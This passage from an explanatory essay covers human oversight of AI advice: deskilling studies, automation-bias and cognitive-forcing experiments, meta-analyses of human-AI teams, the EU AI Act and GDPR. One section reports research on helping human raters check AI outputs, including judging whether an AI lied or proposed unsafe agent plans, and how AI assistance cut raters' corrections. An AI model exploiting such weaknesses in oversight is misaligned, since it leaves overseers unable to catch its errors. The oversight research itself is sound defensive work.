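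Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI's on-screen box might fade once doctors stop using the AI permanently. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough for their performance to fall without it.

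The Norwegian result is also compatible with some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall in the detection rate to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial lasted years for some of them, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

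A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues has the same difficulty. Over three years, unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Together, the Japanese study and the Norwegian trial make a large and permanent loss of skill look less likely. Neither rules out a drop in attention among doctors who use AI only on some days, as happens in any hospital where the software is not in every room.

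### Whether the doctor or the machine reads first

In MASAI, the software assessed each mammogram first, so the radiologists could not form an opinion independent of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used the opposite order. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had been suspicious. This method found more cancers than conventional double reading, and a missing mark could not make the readers less careful because they never saw the software's marks.

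ScreenTrustCAD's order takes more labour, with 200 readings for every 100 mammograms plus the extra meetings, compared with about 112 readings in MASAI. A programme with enough radiologists can use independent readings, but one that is short of them may do better with MASAI's order, since a delayed reading can also lead to deaths.

A possible middle course is for one radiologist to record her own finding before seeing the AI's marks. She would have to look again whenever the two disagreed, but the hospital would have a record of what she found unaided in each case and whether she then changed her mind for better or worse. It could use this record to track her unaided skill continuously, which MASAI's design does not allow.

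In colonoscopy, an endoscopist cannot easily examine a patient first without the software and then with it. She would have to withdraw the camera once, then repeat the examination on a patient who may be in discomfort. Hospitals therefore have to find another way to maintain endoscopists' skill at working without the software.

### Keeping up unaided practice

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, along with tests of competence. The sessions without AI are close to Bainbridge's remedy of a short period of manual control in each shift.

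The Polish centres had in effect already adopted the first part. After AI was introduced, their doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47 per cent) without it, which is far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. If the software caused the fall in detection, practice alone did not prevent it. The doctors may also need to know how well they are doing without AI, so they notice when their search has become narrower.

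An audit can detect a drop in a doctor's unaided detection rate, but only slowly. If the true rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the drop and as many after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change with an ordinary statistical test. Several of the Norwegian doctors took months to do 100. A hospital would therefore have to pool the results of many doctors, or watch for quicker signs such as how long each doctor takes to withdraw the camera.

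Days without AI may also harm patients. In the later period at the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 when the software was off than when it was on. Practice on recorded videos avoids that risk and immediately shows the doctor what she missed. It lets her practise spotting polyps but not looking behind folds, because somebody else has already steered the camera.

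## Experiments on getting people to notice wrong advice

A doctor who has kept up her unaided skills still has to use them when the software is wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do this. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that got steadily worse. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

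Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers paired each recording with the picture of a different one, as a further clue that the system was broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

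With the AI, participants classified 81 per cent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block but better in the other three, so they caught some of its errors. In those blocks they would have done better still without the AI. The group that answered before seeing the AI's advice shows this, because its first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed.

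Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported a decline.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first ended up right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. Each recording had only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so any physician who first disagreed with the AI was right. But the group's final answers were worse than its first ones, so some physicians must have switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one.

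The physicians' rate of disagreement with the AI was a strong clue that something had changed. A physician who judges 80 per cent of recordings correctly, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on 26 per cent of recordings in the first block, 44 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the last. But the physicians couldn't tell from a disagreement who was wrong, because nobody told them the right answers. Their confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though their accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

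A real fault would probably be subtler than ten wrong answers in a row, and a real doctor would know more about the patient. All participants did the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or the mismatched pictures may explain part of the result. Still, the trial weakens the case for asking a radiologist to record her own finding first, at least as a way to stop her from following bad advice. The record would remain useful because a hospital that pooled first answers from all its doctors could see disagreement with the AI rise from a quarter of cases to a half, even if no individual doctor noticed.

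### Making people think first

Asking people for an answer before showing them advice is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes them think before they accept a machine's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and got a more encouraging result.

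The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered advice, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the table combines them.

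| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient, but people with these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing designs brought no significant gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the overall share of right answers by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, which implies that people with forcing designs also rejected or missed some good advice.

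Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but rated them only slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, and those differences could be due to chance. More clearly, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the advice was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the one whose users catch the fewest errors.

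Forcing also helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort. Among these people, the share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

The two experiments' results may differ because mistakes were easier to recognise in the meal experiment. The meal AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that the AI's list left it out. A physician who heard a murmur and then read "normal" could only play the same recording again. Another possible reason is that the physicians had been told their AI was 96 per cent accurate, and at first it was, while the meal AI made errors at a steady rate.

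The comparison groups differed too. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing people to think first with showing them suggestions and explanations, and the explanations may have made the wrong advice more persuasive. In the study of physicians, both groups saw only a one-word answer. Nobody has yet varied these conditions within a single experiment. But in both studies, people who received wrong advice did worse than people without advice, whether or not they had to think first.

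### Why explanations often fail

Explanations ought to help people reject bad advice by exposing faulty reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the studies that seemed to confirm this used AIs far more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with an AI that scored 87 per cent by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate than the people, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they understand nothing better.

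Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But they did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

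The beer reviews suggest how this happens. The explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, a reader could see the highlighted praise, agree that the review was positive and never reach the complaint. Explaining the case for both answers weakened this effect in a pilot study but did not make people more accurate overall.

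Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort. Checking an explanation of a reading comprehension answer may take as long as reading the passage, in which case the explanation gives people no more reason to check than before.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, and a worker earns an extra 30 cents for each error she catches. Checking an answer earns her 3 cents on average. If a check takes 30 seconds and her time is worth 10 dollars an hour, it costs her about 8 cents, so she is better off accepting every answer unchecked. An explanation that cut the check to 10 seconds would lower the cost to just under 3 cents and make checking worthwhile. Tripling her reward would also make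 it worthwhile. But if the AI were wrong only one time in 50, even the 10-second check would cost her more than it earned.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On harder ones, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and people also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

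The maze suits this argument unusually well because a route through a maze is much easier to follow than to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If a program states that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it. If a program predicts that a defendant will miss a court date because of his age and record, a judge can confirm those facts and still not know whether the prediction is right. The paper argues that most tasks are more like the second example, whatever form the explanation takes. A person can sometimes check an answer without any explanation, as Allegheny's screeners could by opening a family's records.

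Fok and Weld also separated two meanings of appropriate reliance. Accepting an answer is appropriate in outcome only if the answer is right, but it is appropriate as a strategy if the person had good reason to expect the machine to do better than she would. A physician who follows an AI that has been right 96 per cent of the time may therefore be acting sensibly even on the one occasion it misleads her. Her choice is harder to defend if she has kept disagreeing with the AI over 20 recordings.

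### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A careful reviewer can make an accurate machine's results worse. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects 5 of its 10 errors but wrongly changes 6 of its 90 right answers. She has caught half the errors and left 93 per cent of the right answers alone, but the final score is 90 + 5 − 6 = 89, one lower than the machine's score without her.

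If a is the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils, then:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − as

In the next table, her skill stays the same, with c at 50 per cent and s at 6 in 90, and only the machine changes.

| Machine right, of 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final score | Share of right answers she could spoil and break even |
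|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 76 | 33% |
| 80 | 10 | 5.3 | 84.7 | 12.5% |
| 90 | 5 | 6 | 89 | 5.6% |
| 99 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 92.9 | 0.5% |

The person checking the answers raises the weakest machine's score by 16 points and lowers the strongest machine's by 6. A better machine leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Her results with the strongest machine might be worse in practice, because its remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones.

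The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the machine's ten errors were missed cancers and the reviewer's six were unnecessary recalls, a clinic might well prefer her 89 to the machine's 90.

### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of −0.23 means the combination did worse by about a quarter of that spread.

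| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, people better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

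The first two rows show that the measured benefit of AI depends on the comparison. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have worked better still. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from combining people and AI but defined effectiveness inconsistently. A study that compares doctors with AI only to doctors without it can report a benefit even if the AI alone would have done better than both.

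Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and creative tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers.

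The last two rows match the reviewer's arithmetic, and one team's experiments give an example of each. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time alone and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference on average.

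The experiments varied greatly, so the averages do not predict how any one system will perform. They also covered few ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show whether this helped or hurt.

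Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argued that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants answered about 30 questions in a single session, without practising first or seeing the correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

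Feedback mattered most when people also had explanations. In those comparisons, the average against the better of the two was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Someone who learns the right answer each time can work out which explanations go with wrong answers. But the positive average comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No experiment had randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

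Berger and colleagues also cite Jessica Hullman and others, who object that some of these experiments gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. A poor result in such an experiment does not show that people are biased. But in many real jobs people also have too little information, and in some, like child-welfare screening, they also get little feedback.

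### Helping people rate AI answers

AI companies ask people to rate their models' answers, then use the ratings to train and test the models. Rating gets harder as the answers get longer and more specialised. "Amplified oversight" is Google DeepMind researchers' term for using AI to help people supervise other AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

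The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its final verdict was the most common one. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online, several of whom voted on each sentence, judged 80.6 per cent correctly.

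On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, however, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Deferring only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping raters with the doubtful sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the verdict was right, reaching 86 per cent, but significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. A display of two opposing arguments neither helped nor misled them. The best design showed only the search results and quotations and left out the AI's reasoning and verdict:

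| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The second gain could be due to chance, but the quotations at least did no harm when the AI was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a rater can compare the quotation with the sentence herself. When several raters with this help voted on each doubtful sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

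Practice may explain some of that last improvement, because the researchers compared these votes with unaided votes that the same pool of raters had cast in an earlier round. By a later round, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The search results and quotations then no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. A company would have to keep retesting the help it gives raters as they gain experience.

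Two 2026 studies, both co-written by Rishub Jain, who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks and found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, and people answered 49.9 per cent correctly. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3 per cent. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right.

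Deferring to people could do little here because they were no better than the AI on questions where the AI had low confidence. On a set of these questions, people alone were right 28.4 per cent of the time. Showing them the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised this to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers, and they became only slightly better at rejecting wrong ones.

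Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, many of them about whether an AI had lied or was planning something dangerous, and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent of the items. The human answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7 per cent, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. The human answers were therefore right on 62.5 per cent of the items (65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5). Picking the right answer whenever the two disagreed would give 78.0 per cent (65.3 + 12.7).

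Some of that 12.7 per cent may be luck. On a question with two possible answers, a person who tossed a coin would be right on half of the AI's errors, but no system could predict when the coin would be right. None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried came close to 78 per cent. They tested 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, and even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

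The AI's help also removed many of the raters' useful corrections. In one design, raters saw three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the AI broke the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| | Without help | Three answers (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Raters right, Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
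| Raters right, Gemini wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The first row shows little difference with the help, but the other rows show that raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors with it and made up for this by agreeing more often when the AI was right. On a set of questions about lying, raters who chose one of the three listed answers picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time when the AI favoured a wrong one, even though the right answer was on the screen and they could not see which one the AI favoured. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the help caused the differences.

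The loss of corrections matters most where a missed error is dangerous. In one set of detailed plans by AI agents, unaided raters recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe ones. The figure fell to 81.2 per cent when raters saw three suggested answers and to 84.9 per cent when the task was split into parts. Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, as in the DeepMind study, or asking for their own judgement first. They want researchers to test both methods on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because a system that consults people only when the AI is unsure would never show them those answers.

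## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The experiments on wrong advice give little reason to assume that people will catch a machine's errors just because they are told to look. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, nevertheless makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*.

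The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the overseer is probably a recruiter at the chain.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Their oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

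The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could build in a button that halts the CV program, or specify that a recruiter at the supermarket should reread a sample of the rejected CVs each week. In either case, the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

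Article 14 then lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it misreads CVs with career breaks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a ranking once they have seen it |
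| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 72 is a rank among applicants and not a 72 per cent chance of doing the job well |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can interview the applicant it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it before it sends out rejections |

This list doesn't require the recruiter to approve each ranking before it takes effect. The supermarket could let the program reject applicants by itself while she watches, which would put her on the loop. The American rule on medical translations is stricter in this respect, because it requires a qualified translator to review each text it covers.

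Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, but Article 14 names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility for addressing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness is a modest aim, because the recruiter could know about automation bias and still believe that it affects only other people. Most of the translators in the *QE4PE* trial believed that highlights had not influenced them, although the highlights had changed how much they edited. The provider could do more by changing the screen, for instance with a cognitive forcing step that hides the ranking until the recruiter has read some of the CVs, but Article 14 does not specifically require one.

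### Two people for biometric identification

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, so the exception can cover many of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

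The word "separately" matters because a second checker may catch far fewer errors after seeing the first one's decision. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches in a month, and each checker wrongly confirms 10 in 100. If two checkers work independently, one false match gets through on average. Now suppose the second checker can see the first one's approval and accepts it without looking half the time. Of the 10 false matches the first checker confirmed, the second accepts 5 without looking and wrongly confirms an average of 0.5 of the rest, so 5.5 get through. Even independent checkers will let through more than one if the false matches are close lookalikes, because the same faces will fool both of them.

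### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also has to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
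- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them
- tell people when a system of certain kinds, including CV sorters, makes or assists a decision about them.

"Support" presumably includes time, but the article sets no minimum. If the recruiter has five hours a day to oversee 400 applications, she has 45 seconds for each. That may not be enough time to read the CV, even if she has the training to recognise a bad rejection and the authority to reverse it.

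The deployer also has no explicit duty to find out whether its overseers catch errors. The supermarket's logs might help if they record how often the recruiter overrode the program and how long she had each CV open. But override rates alone would not show whether she was still checking. To find out, the supermarket would have to slip in some CVs that it knew the program had ranked wrongly.

### Dates, guidance and standards

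These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but less than a week before, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as CV sorters and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the obligations have not changed.

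The Omnibus softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support it. Article 26 still requires that the people assigned to oversight be trained.

The delay was meant to give businesses time to absorb technical standards and guidelines, many of which were still unfinished in July. The Commission published guidelines in November 2026, but *Label Me This* (Jones Walker, 2026) explains that they cover Article 50, which requires people to be told when they are interacting with AI or looking at its output. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14.

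The European standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and the German public could comment on it until 7 October 2026. The table of contents of the draft's German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and on keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other. If the final text requires real tests under those headings, it could fill some of the gaps in the two articles.

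A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider designing an oversight screen in December 2026 could consult the draft oversight standard, but following it did not create that presumption. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, with any comments held over for the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, critics of the draft may have to wait until the second edition for changes.

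### When a score amounts to a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

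The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and then argue that a human had decided. Europe's data protection authorities responded in their guidelines by saying that the person's involvement must be meaningful, which requires the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it had just supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was too low.

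The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection. The agency would owe them nothing because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Whether producing a score counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how much the score determines the lender's decision, even if a human makes that decision.

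The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and counting outcomes can mislead. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be rubber-stamping the scores, or they may be reading each file carefully and finding that the scores are nearly always right. The bank could find out by giving its officers old files with some scores altered. If their decisions follow the altered scores, the scores are determining the outcomes. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created such a test, and the staff's decisions often did not follow the wrong score.

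The two laws set different tests for human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, while the test in the SCHUFA ruling is whether human judgement made any real difference. The supermarket chain's recruiter could therefore have every power in Article 14 but never use it, and the chain would still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating in July 2026, according to White & Case.

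### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and a third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful", usually through training or explanations.

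Green first objects that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. Someone who approves every algorithmic recommendation can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who use their discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases, as participants did in his experiments with Yiling Chen. Explanations and training do not reliably fix this.

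Green's second objection, which follows from the first, is that oversight policies create a false sense of security and reduce the pressure on the people who chose and built the system. For example, a welfare agency might want to detect fraud with an algorithm that critics have shown often accuses innocent people. The agency promises that an official will review every accusation, which seems to answer the critics, and goes ahead. If the official cannot tell the false accusations from the true ones, the promise has only allowed the agency to use a faulty tool. When someone is wrongly accused, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

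He proposed to reverse the order. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The welfare agency would have to test its officials on cases with known answers, and if they missed most of the false accusations, it could not offer their review as a safeguard.

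The AI Act partly answers this objection. Oversight under Article 14 chiefly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. But describing oversight is much easier than showing that it works, and the assessment goes to a regulator without a public vote.

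Green's proposal also has difficulties. Evidence from one office may not hold in another, or in the same office years later, when many of the staff have never worked without the tool. An agency also has to compare the algorithm with what it would otherwise do, and unaided officials can be biased and inconsistent too. Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people never help. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores because they could open the original records. Yet that exception supports his proposal, because it could be discovered only by studying what the screeners did.

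### Professionals overseeing biased advice

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two areas that the Act treats as high-risk. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a generic AI whose advice was discriminatory, and others used one programmed to be fair.

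The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In later interviews, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

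These were experimental decisions, so nobody lost a job or a loan, and people might be more careful when the stakes are real. But the result is what one would expect from this kind of error. Suppose a program recommends 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of equally qualified women. In a batch of five men and five women, the recruiter would typically see three men and two women recommended, which looks ordinary. She would need to compare about 100 men with 100 women to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. Reading individual CVs carefully cannot replace that comparison, and Article 14's power to override a single output does not provide it.

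The fair AI changed the outcome more than the overseers did. This supports Green's view that institutions should first ask whether the system is fit to use.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who was supposed to catch the error may then become a "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes the term from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

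One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they made errors that stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on those errors, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them just when flying became difficult, much as Bainbridge had predicted.

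The recruiter could be in the same position. If the CV program turns out to have rejected hundreds of qualified women, the supermarket's records will show that a trained employee with the power to override the program was on duty throughout. Article 26 offers her some protection because it requires the chain to give her authority and support. She could argue that 45 seconds for each CV was not support, but she would be making that argument after the harm had happened, and neither article determines who is to blame.

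### What makes oversight effective

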